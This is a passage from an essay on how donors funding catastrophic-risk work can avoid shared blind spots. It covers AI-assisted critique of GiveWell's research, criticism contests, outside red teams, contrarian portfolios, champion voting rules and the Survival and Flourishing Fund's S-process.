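GiveWell has also tried using AI models to critique its research. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) reports tests in six areas of GiveWell's grantmaking between May and September 2025. Each test took about 75 minutes of staff time and usually produced around 15 criticisms. About 85% of the criticisms seemed unimportant or came from a misunderstanding, and some cited evidence that did not exist. The useful ones included that better housing, rather than mosquito nets, may explain part of the fall in malaria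 deaths.

By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that the share of useful AI criticisms had doubled to about 30%. GiveWell tested models that are now more than a year old, so today's models would probably do better. How people use the models also matters. *GiveWell’s AI red-teaming limitations aren’t a model problem* describes a system in which several AI agents propose criticisms, check the citations and challenge each other's findings. About 90% of the criticisms passed these checks, though the system's developer warned that the checks might be too lenient.

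GiveWell found the models most helpful in areas that its staff had studied least, so they could be valuable for neglected approaches to catastrophic risk. But the nine models in Kohli's test were worth about two independent critics, and donors who all used the same few models would have another shared source of advice.

### Criticism contests

A contest can reach critics a funder would not have thought to hire. Three contests connected with effective altruism attracted more than 500 entries in total.

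| Contest | Entries | Prize money | Known effect on grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's Change Our Mind (2022) | 49 | $119,500 | Small shifts between programmes expected |
| Effective altruism criticism contest (2022) | 341 | $120,000 | No published estimate |
| Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews (2023) | 135 | $225,000 | No published estimate |

GiveWell ran a contest for criticism of its cost-effectiveness calculations. It awarded two prizes of $20,000, eight of $5,000 and 39 of $500, and paid another $20,000 for an earlier critique that had inspired the contest. A staff member read every entry and listed 100 suggestions. One of the two top entries proposed changes to GiveWell's analysis of a water treatment programme, which GiveWell expected to alter its estimate by 5–10%. The other, by Noah Haber, argued that a funder who picks the programmes with the highest estimates will tend to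 pick those it has overestimated, which is a form of the winner's curse within a single organisation.

GiveWell did not expect any entry to its contest to add a charity to its list or remove one. The critique that inspired the contest may have mattered more. In it, three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute argued that the benefits of treating children for intestinal worms fade over time. GiveWell expected this to lower its estimate for such programmes by 10–30%, and thought that making the change earlier would have affected $2–8 million of funding. The critique was published two months before GiveWell announced its contest, though the effective altruism contest was already open, and the critique later won $1,000 in it.

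The effective altruism contest had a much wider scope. *Announcing a contest* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022) invited criticism of any idea or organisation in the movement and offered up to $100,000 extra for work likely to cause a major change of course. The judges gave prizes to 31 entries, the largest worth $25,000, but did not award the extra money. The announced panel included Open Philanthropy's chief of staff, a research fellow at Longview and several people from the Centre for Effective Altruism. Judges with a conflict of interest were supposed to step aside, and no judge could veto a winner.

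The prize money came from the FTX Future Fund. The judges considered an essay arguing that the movement's reliance on Bankman-Fried's fortune had created conflicts of interest. It won nothing, though a judge later recommended it to readers. After the results came out, a reader asked why nobody had looked into where the fortune came from, and FTX went bankrupt that November.

Hindsight makes the essay's failure to win a prize look worse than it was. With 341 entries, at least one losing essay was likely to seem prophetic a few months later, and this one was about conflicts of interest, not fraud. A prize would not have exposed the fraud, but it might have persuaded a few charities to depend less on FTX's money.

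Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) held a contest for arguments that could change its views on when very powerful AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Schukraft reported six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000 in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. A reader asked how much the winning entries had changed the judges' views, and was told that they had not changed them much. Most of the winners were less worried about AI than the judges, as one would expect from a contest for the best challenges to Open Philanthropy's position.

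Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament that it considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI. In the tournament, 169 people made private forecasts and then debated them for months. Specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, while people with excellent forecasting records put it at about 0.4%, and the debate barely narrowed the gap. Nobody had entered the tournament in the contest, and Open Philanthropy had not specifically funded it. But Open Philanthropy had recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research before the contest began, so the prize did not cause that grant.

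Alex Bates, a self-described relative outsider to effective altruism, won money in all three contests, a total of $55,000. This suggests that outsiders can win, but all three sets of judges rewarded the same critic, whose main theme was that funders should handle uncertainty in their models more carefully. That is good advice for people who already agree that a numerical model should guide the decision. Hundreds of entries may therefore add fewer independent judgments than one would expect, because the judges choose which entries people remember.

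### The Covid inquiry's red teams

Hallett's inquiry into Britain's pandemic planning recommended that all four governments use red teams from outside government and the civil service to challenge the "principles, evidence, policies and advice" behind their planning for major emergencies (Scottish Government, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, 2026). The word "principles" matters most, because a team that could examine only the evidence might have corrected the expected number of influenza deaths without asking why influenza was the only pandemic in the plan.

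Ministers agreed that red teams work but, as Markson reported, did not commit to bringing in outsiders. The government later assigned red-teaming to its own Government Office for Science (UK Government, 2025). Officials planned a trial in autumn 2025 and a wider service by autumn 2026, which the Cabinet Office and other departments could use "on a case by case basis" to test their plans.

Scientists from another part of government may well find errors that a department has missed. The greater weakness is that the department can choose not to ask them, and officials who did not follow up the warnings from Exercise Alice seem unlikely to ask for further warnings.

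Britain had many such warnings. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024), an exercise in Northern Ireland concluded in December 2003 that planners needed to discuss how to prevent a virus's initial spread as well as how to deal with its effects. The UK-wide strategy of 2011 still assumed that nobody could stop the initial spread. An outside red team might have repeated the point more forcefully, but its report would have changed little unless someone had been required to act on it.

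### Critics who share the funder's assumptions

Many people object that a funder that chooses and pays its own critics will get criticism it finds acceptable. The critics will share its assumptions, and if they say something uncomfortable, the funder can ignore them.

GiveWell's red team consisted of its own employees, yet it found mistakes that affected tens of millions of dollars in funding. People who share a funder's assumptions are often better placed to find an outdated figure or a missing check because they know where to look, but they are much worse at questioning those assumptions.

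Suppose any critic has a 30% chance of noticing an ordinary error in a plan. An outsider also has a 30% chance of noticing an error that comes from the funder's assumptions, while an insider has only a 3% chance. If the critics work separately, the chance that at least one of them notices each kind of error is:

| Critics | Ordinary error | Error from a shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Five insiders | 83% | 14% |
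| Ten insiders | 97% | 26% |
| Five insiders and one outsider | 88% | 40% |
| Three insiders and three outsiders | 88% | 69% |

Adding one outsider does more to expose a shared assumption than adding five insiders. The figures are invented. Real outsiders may be worse at finding ordinary errors because they know less about the subject, and they may share assumptions with each other. But mixing insiders and outsiders would still be better even if the numbers changed by a fairly large amount.

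Critics paid by the donors may soften their criticism, because in a field with so few funders most qualified people hope for a future grant. The donors could pay a fixed fee in advance, whatever the critics conclude, but the critics would still hope for future money. Researchers with permanent university jobs and experts from other fields depend less on these donors.

A funder with the power to ignore its critics will sometimes do so for bad reasons, but it also needs to be able to reject bad criticism. Suppose 80% of plans are sound, and a red team raises a serious objection to 70% of flawed plans and 30% of sound ones. A plan that draws a serious objection then has only a 37% chance of being flawed, up from 20% before the review. Cancelling every such plan would eliminate more sound plans than flawed ones, but ignoring the objections would waste evidence. The sensible response is usually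 to pay for a test that can settle whether the plan is flawed.

### A workable procedure

The ten donors who plan to spend $100 million on vaccines because their adviser dismissed clean air could hire six critics for two weeks each, for about $48,000. The adviser would choose three who know the field well. The other three should come from outside the adviser's circle, and the adviser should have no say over them. A donor who uses a different adviser could choose two of these, and researchers who work on clean air could choose the third. Everyone would know that the critic the researchers chose had an interest in the result.

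The critics should see the finished plan, the evidence behind it, and a list of the approaches the adviser rejected, with reasons, since a shared mistake is more likely to be on that list than among the approved grants. The adviser can remove applicants' private information and anything that would help someone make a weapon. Before reading the adviser's conclusions, each critic should write down which approaches look most promising. The adviser should keep the material short enough to check. GiveWell's main model for mosquito nets had grown to 225 lines, and its staff thought such complexity had caused at least two errors.

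People defend plans they have already announced, so the critics should start once the adviser has a full draft and report about two months before the donors commit their money. They should send the report to the adviser and all the donors at the same time, and the adviser should then have a month to answer each main point in writing. If the adviser receives the report first and summarises it, the donors may again hear several opinions that all come from one person.

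Before the critics begin, the donors should agree on a decision that the findings can change. They could hold back $5 million and promise to spend it on a trial of whichever neglected approach the critics recommend most strongly, unless seven of the ten donors vote against it. The critics could not cancel any vaccine grants, because too many of their objections would be wrong. If the critics found that a grant could cause severe and irreversible harm, the grant would go to a vote of all the donors under the shared veto.

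If there is a 30% chance that the adviser wrongly dismissed clean air, and a 69% chance that this mix of critics would notice the mistake, the procedure cuts the chance that all ten donors miss clean air from 30% to about 9%. That assumes the critics' warning always leads to a trial. The donors would also sometimes pay for a trial of an approach that doesn't work, at a cost of up to 5% of the budget.

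A year later, the donors should publish what the critics found and which grants changed, as GiveWell did. They should not give up if the first few reviews change nothing, because even with an adviser this fallible, three reviews of separate decisions would all fail to rescue a neglected approach about half the time. The donors can test the critics more quickly by planting a serious error in a practice plan and counting how many critics find it.

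## Deliberately contrarian portfolios

A contrarian portfolio is a set of grants that are useful if the prevailing strategy is wrong, whether or not other donors like them. For example, donors who back vaccines are assuming that a vaccine will arrive in time to matter, so a contrarian grant would help if one doesn't. The $5 million that the ten donors hold back for a neglected approach would be a very small contrarian portfolio.

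| Grant | Popular with other donors? | Useful if vaccines come too late? | Contrarian? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second factory for standard vaccines | Yes | No | No |
| Vaccines grown in tobacco plants | No | No | No |
| A trial of clean air in schools | No | Yes | Yes |
| A stockpile of reusable masks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If vaccines come too late, growing them in tobacco plants will be as useless as building a second vaccine factory, even though a donor who paid for the plants might feel very independent. Masks would still protect people in that case, even if many already buy them, but extra money for something popular may add little.

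### Many grants, one assumption

Suppose a donor makes 20 small grants to researchers who study different ways to keep AI systems under control. Each project helps only if AI companies adopt what the researchers find. There is a 50% chance that they will, and if they do, each grant has a 20% chance of success.

On average two of the 20 grants succeed, but there is a 51% chance that they all fail. If the grants were independent, each with the same overall 10% chance of success, that risk would be only 12%. Making 100 grants of this kind would lower the risk of total failure only from 51% to 50%. Replacing ten of the 20 grants with projects that work only if the companies refuse to cooperate, such as helping governments enforce limits, would help much more. If those projects have the same 20% chance of success when the companies refuse, the average is still two successes, and the risk of total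 failure drops to 11%.

A donor can check for this problem by listing what must be true for each grant to work, then adding up the money that depends on each condition. Conditions like "the project is well run" don't help, because they apply to every grant.

### How much to give the alternative

Suppose donors are 70% confident in strategy A and 30% confident in strategy B, and money spent on the wrong one achieves nothing. If returns are constant, a dollar for A is worth 0.7 on average and a dollar for B is worth 0.3, so all the money should go to A.

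Returns usually diminish, though. If the benefit rises with the square root of spending, as in the earlier influenza example, the donors should maximise

0.7√a + 0.3√b,

where *a* and *b* are the amounts for A and B. At the best split, another dollar does equal good in either place, so 0.7/√a = 0.3/√b. That gives b/a = (0.3/0.7)² ≈ 0.18, and B gets about 16% of the money.

With $100 million, this split produces a benefit of 9.2 if A is right and 3.9 if B is right. Giving everything to A would produce 10 if A is right and nothing if B is right. By splitting the money, the donors give up 8% of the benefit in the more likely case but raise the average benefit from 7 to 7.6.

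The 16% depends heavily on how fast returns diminish. If each doubling of the money adds the same benefit, B should get 30%. If the benefit is proportional to spending raised to the power of 0.8, B should get only 1.4%. The 16% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how fast returns diminish for AI safety or pandemic work.

The contrarian share is also a share of the whole field's money. If nine donors with $10 million each have put everything into A, a tenth with the same budget should give all of it to B. If each of the ten instead gave B $1.6 million separately, B might receive ten grants that are each too small to pay for a trial.

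The 70% may come from a single adviser, in which case it matters how much the donors trust that adviser and whether they mistake repetition for extra evidence.

| Basis for the donors' confidence | Chance that A is right | Best share for B |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser's 70%, accepted in full | 70% | 16% |
| One adviser's 70%, with an even chance that the adviser knows nothing useful | 60% | 31% |
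| Two donors who each reached 70% from separate evidence | 84% | 3% |
| Ten donors who each reached 70% from separate evidence | 99.98% | Almost nothing |

The last two rows start from even odds and multiply in the odds from each piece of evidence, so two donors who each give 7 to 3 produce combined odds of 49 to 9. If ten donors repeat one adviser's estimate, one of the first two rows is correct. Someone who mistakes them for ten independent judges will conclude that B should get nothing, when it should get 16% or even 31%.

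Doubt about the adviser changes the split only if it changes the average estimate. If the true figure is equally likely to be 60% or 80%, the donors should still act on 70%, but they would have more reason to pay for research. An experiment that showed for certain which strategy was right would be worth up to $42 million of the $100 million, because spending the remaining $58 million on the right strategy would do as much good as splitting the full $100 million does on average. Real experiments are far less conclusive, but a grant that tests B can be worth making even if B is probably wrong.

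### Letting one champion decide

A committee that needs a majority will rarely fund a project that most of its members think is based on a mistake. Many venture capital firms avoid this problem by letting one partner approve investments in young companies. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, surveyed 55 of the largest venture firms investing in American start-ups, and 35 replied. For seed investments, the earliest kind, 60% let one partner go ahead whatever the others thought, and another 30% did so unless somebody vetoed the deal.

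Only 20% used a champion rule at the next stage, and even fewer did for more mature companies. Most of the firms invest at every stage, so these were largely the same partners changing their rule as companies grew. Partners seem to have rarely used their vetoes. In 90% of committees, one enthusiastic partner was enough in practice for a seed investment.

Malenko and colleagues attribute the pattern to the heavy tail of early-stage returns, in which a few enormous successes supply much of the total. Suppose five partners each score one quality of a company, such as its team or its market, and the company's value is the sum of the five scores. Suppose also that the scores are heavy-tailed, so that the chance of a score above *x* is 1/x^1.5. The total will exceed 100 if at least one score exceeds 100, which has a chance of about 0.5%, or if all five exceed 20, which has a chance of about one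 in six billion. An outstanding company will therefore usually have one exceptional quality and several ordinary ones, and most partners will see nothing special.

If scores follow a normal distribution, which has thin tails, the opposite is true. The chance of five scores each being two standard deviations above average is about one in 160 million, but a single score ten standard deviations above average is far less likely. A majority vote is then a good way to find the best companies.

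In the 2020 draft's numerical example, a fund with five partners makes 25 investments. Its chance of at least one tenfold success is 55.7% under the champion rule, 20.2% under majority rule and 15% if everyone must agree. These figures come from a model with inputs chosen to resemble venture capital, not from the performance of real funds. The *Journal of Finance* accepted a revised version, *Catching outliers*, in July 2024. The abstract of that version keeps the survey's main finding and the conclusion about heavy tails but doesn't repeat the percentages.

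The value of work on catastrophic risk may also be heavy-tailed, since one neglected idea could matter more than a hundred ordinary grants. But nobody has shown that different grantmakers notice different strengths in the way the model requires. The firms' habits suggest a sensible compromise in which donors let one champion approve a small trial but require wider agreement before spending much more on it.

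### Champions at one accelerator

*How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?* (Fitzgerald and Ray, 2025) tested decision rules on real scores from an American accelerator, a programme that gives start-ups money and training. Between 2017 and 2019, the accelerator's staff, working alone, first scored applicants from written material. They scored the remaining applicants again after joint interviews and group discussions. The accelerator then funded those with the highest average scores.

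Fitzgerald and Ray compared start-ups that the accelerator funded with those that would have taken their places under a different rule.

| Comparison | Start-ups | Failure rate | Later valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score after group interviews, against average solo score | 182 | 14 points lower | About 34% higher |
| Average score after group interviews, against highest single score | 111 | 11 points lower | About 32% lower |

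Group evaluation did better than solo evaluation on both measures. Averaging scores avoided more failures than using the highest single score, which stands in for a champion, but the champion's picks were worth more among companies with a known valuation. Both valuation results are only weakly significant and based on 119 and 79 companies.

The accelerator gave money and training to every start-up in the "average score" group and to none of the alternatives, which could explain some of the difference in failures. It would not explain why the champion's picks, which did not get this help, had higher valuations. But valuations exist only for companies that went on to raise more money, so a few survivors may make the champion's picks look better than they were. Hacamo (2025), in *Discussion of “Group Decision Making Under Real World Uncertainty”*, warned that with outcomes this rare, a handful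 of companies could determine the results.

The judges also didn't know that one high score might decide the outcome. Real champions might be more cautious, as the partners at Draper Fisher Jurvetson were. The group interviews gave judges both their colleagues' opinions and new facts about the founders, so the study can't show how much the discussion itself helped.

A foundation's staff can interview applicants together and question each other's reasoning, then let one staff member fund a trial that the others would have rejected.

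### The S-process, step by step

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses an algorithm called the S-process, short for "simulation process", to protect minority opinions in a similar way. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes these steps:

1. Several people, called recommenders, evaluate the applications. For each one, they enter a curve showing how much good another dollar would do as the grant grows.
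2. The algorithm gives the recommenders turns. On each turn, some money goes to the application that the recommender's own curves rate highest at that point.
3. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves, and the algorithm calculates the grants again.
4. The funder enters similar curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each of them directs, and can adjust the final grants.

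Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each direct $200,000, in steps of $100,000. Ana and Carla value the first dollar given to a vaccine laboratory at 10, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily, reaching zero once the laboratory has $500,000. For a mask maker, their value starts at 7 and falls to zero at $300,000. They see no value in a clean air trial. Ben's value for the clean air trial starts at 10 and falls to zero at $400,000. His value for the laboratory starts at 4 and falls to zero at $200,000, and he sees no value in the mask maker.

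| Turn | Recommender | Value of the next dollar | $100,000 goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Laboratory 10, masks 7 | Laboratory |
| 2 | Ben | Clean air 10, laboratory 2 | Clean air |
| 3 | Carla | Laboratory 8, masks 7 | Laboratory |
| 4 | Ana | Masks 7, laboratory 6 | Masks |
| 5 | Ben | Clean air 7.5, laboratory 0 | Clean air |
| 6 | Carla | Laboratory 6, masks 4.7 | Laboratory |

Clean air gets $200,000. It would get $100,000 if the algorithm averaged the three curves, and nothing if each project needed a majority.

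In practice, the S-Process now includes some averaging. According to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve recommenders were divided into three tracks, Main, Freedom and Fairness. A simulated recommender, which used the average of everyone's curves, accounted for $3.6 million of the $34.3 million total. Of the 88 recommendations listed, 30 came entirely from a single track, though they made up only 13% of the money. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $1.6 million, of which the Freedom track recommended 97%.

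These figures show that one track's support can be enough to get a project funded, but the tracks disagreed less than the figures suggest. A track may like a project but have little reason to add money once another track has funded it.

The process also depends on people expressing their views accurately as curves. A recommender in the 2026 round complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that several people had not done this. One experienced colleague's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the colleague changed them when challenged. The recommender also objected to buggy software, a workload far above the promised 30 hours, and a five-month wait between the application deadline and funding decisions. Someone on the fund's side replied that the round had about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, but recommenders had to form opinions on only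 50. In April and May, trusted individuals had also approved more than $8 million in fast "speculation grants". The recommender still thought the fund's choices probably achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same budget.

Other donors can reuse the fund's evaluations. The fund ran the algorithm with larger budgets, and *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* lists where the extra money would go. The list saves donors a lot of work, but if many of them follow it, the fund becomes another shared adviser.

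### Regrantors, separate budgets and new funders

The S-process can't fund an idea that none of its recommenders likes. Regranting gives more people a chance to spot such an idea, by giving individuals budgets they can grant to others without a committee's approval. The FTX Future Fund used regranting, and Manifund, a charity with an online funding platform, uses it now.

In the earlier example, nine donors who copied a common adviser 60% of the time were all wrong only 1.6% of the time, compared with 30% if they always copied. Even regrantors from the adviser's own circle can therefore help a lot, but only if their budgets are big enough. A regrantor with $200,000 can't pay for a $10 million trial, but could fund a small pilot study whose results might lead another donor to fund the trial.

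A commenter on *announcing manifund regrants*, who had worked on a grantmaking committee and seen FTX's regranting programme, preferred the committee's method of averaging votes. The commenter also proposed a shared office to investigate applicants for all the regrantors. This would avoid duplicate reference checks, but a mistake by the office could mislead every regrantor. There seems to be no published comparison of regrantors' results with a committee's, and FTX went bankrupt too soon for its programme to provide one.

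Worldview diversification is Open Philanthropy's name for dividing its money among several plausible views of what matters most, instead of giving everything to the one that looks best. If all its AI grants turned out to be useless, its grants for global health or animal welfare could still have done a lot of good. But its AI grants could still all depend on a single mistaken strategy. To protect against that, it would have to set aside part of the AI budget for people who reject the main strategy.

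The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned three special rounds for 2026, each with $2–4 million and its own recommenders, for work it may not have funded before. Two of them, on climate change and animal welfare, mostly spread money across causes. The third, on human self-enhancement, is closer to a contrarian bet on AI, because the fund hopes more intelligent humans could keep pace with AI.

A donor could also give a new organisation an endowment, so that it doesn't need anyone's approval each year. If investments earn 5% after inflation, spending $10 million a year takes about $200 million to sustain forever, or about $77 million for ten years. An endowment would have protected the groups that lost Good Ventures' support in 2024, unless it consisted of shares in one AI company. However, trustees with an endowment can ignore good criticism as easily as bad. A ten-year endowment limits this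 risk and costs much less, so it is the better choice for most contrarian work.

New large funders are the most expensive option, and their value as a hedge depends on whether they disagree with the existing ones. In the influenza example, the average benefit was 6 if all $100 million went to the more likely threat and 7.2 with the best split. Two funders with $50 million each would reach 7.1 if each put all its money into a different threat.

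### Weak projects, favoured friends and serious harm

The most practical objection is that contrarian funders will attract projects that everyone else rejected for good reason. Suppose 20% of proposals are good, and the main funder judges 85% of them correctly. About 4% of the proposals it rejects will be good. If a contrarian funder who is right 70% of the time reviews those rejections, about 9% of the ones it approves will be good. Each good project would then have to be worth nearly 11 times its cost for the approved grants to break even.

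The odds are much better for proposals that the main funder never reviewed. If 20% of those are good, about 37% of the ones the contrarian funder approves will be good. A contrarian funder should therefore look first at whole approaches that the main advisers ignore, and be much more careful with individual projects that those advisers have studied and turned down.

Weak projects are also more likely to get funded when money is plentiful. Zvi Mowshowitz, a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021 and 2024, recalled in *The Big Nonprofits Post* that in 2021 he saw few great opportunities and could fund whatever seemed good. In 2024 there were more than twice as many applications, and they were consistently better. If the AI companies' wealth arrives faster than good proposals do, conditions could become more like those of 2021. When no proposal is good enough, contrarian funders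 should be able to save their money for a later round.

Another objection is that champions will favour their friends. Under Malenko and colleagues' own theory, the champion rule stops working when partners care too much about pet projects. When judges at the accelerator worked alone, those who shared a founder's gender, ethnicity or university gave scores 8–11% higher and were 17 percentage points less likely to write any justification for them. Both differences vanished after the group interviews.

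Champions may also put too much weight on whether they like the people. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) found that one venture firm's ratings of founding teams predicted which companies would raise at least $1 million, but not which would succeed on a larger scale. The firm's ratings of the market and the product were better predictors of larger-scale success.

Champions should therefore have to defend their choices to colleagues in writing, even if the colleagues can't overrule them. A fixed budget also helps, because money for a friend then comes out of the champion's other projects. People with a conflict of interest should step aside, though that can't remove every doubt. Two of the six Main Track recommenders in the fund's 2025 round, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their track recommended only $46,000 of the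 institute's $1.6 million, but colleagues in another track might still find it awkward to reject the institute.

The strongest objection is that grants to reduce catastrophic risk can do great harm as well as great good, whereas a venture investor can lose no more than the money invested. Suppose a grant has a 2% chance of doing good worth 100 times its cost, so its average benefit is twice its cost. A 1% chance of harm worth 200 times the cost would cancel all of that benefit. A pure champion rule would fund the grant even if a colleague saw a harm that the champion had missed.

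Because of the unilateralist's curse, grants that could cause severe and irreversible harm should be subject to the shared veto rather than left to a single champion. A public objection is weaker protection than a veto. In 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund let recommenders publicly disown a grant, which would then be marked with an asterisk but could still be funded. Nobody used the option that year.

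### How to judge the results

Even skilled investors expect many disappointments. Jang and Kaplan found that only 32% of one venture firm's investments had later raised more than $10 million in venture funding, and only 13% more than $25 million. A contrarian portfolio will probably have a lower success rate, since it consists of bets that the main advisers expect to lose.

Suppose each grant in a good contrarian portfolio has a 10% chance of success, compared with 2% in a bad one. After ten grants, the good portfolio has a 35% chance of no successes and the bad one has an 82% chance. Ten straight failures are weak evidence of bad judgment, because they are only a little over twice as likely in the bad portfolio. After 25 grants the chances are 7% and 60%, so a record with no successes is more than eight times as likely in the bad portfolio. These figures don't apply if the grants all depend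 on the same belief, because even 25 failures may then reflect a single mistake.

Like insurance, some of the grants can be worth making even if they are never needed. If vaccines arrive quickly in the next pandemic, cleaner air in schools may not matter much, but that wouldn't make the trial of air-cleaning equipment a mistake. It is better to judge the trial by whether it was large enough to show how much the equipment reduces infections, and whether schools could install the equipment within a few months if vaccines failed.

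Before making each grant, the donors should record what has to be true for it to work, what result would count against the approach, and when they expect to know. A reviewer from outside the champions' circle can later check how many grants produced a clear answer. The reviewer should also follow up some projects that the champions considered and rejected, because if those did just as well, the champions' judgment added little.

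If the trial clearly fails and the donors' confidence in strategy B drops from 30% to 10%, they should cut B's share of the budget from 16% to about 1%, the best shares under the square-root curve. If the trial raises their confidence to 50%, B should get half the money and would no longer be a contrarian bet. The donors would then need to look for an assumption that A and B share.
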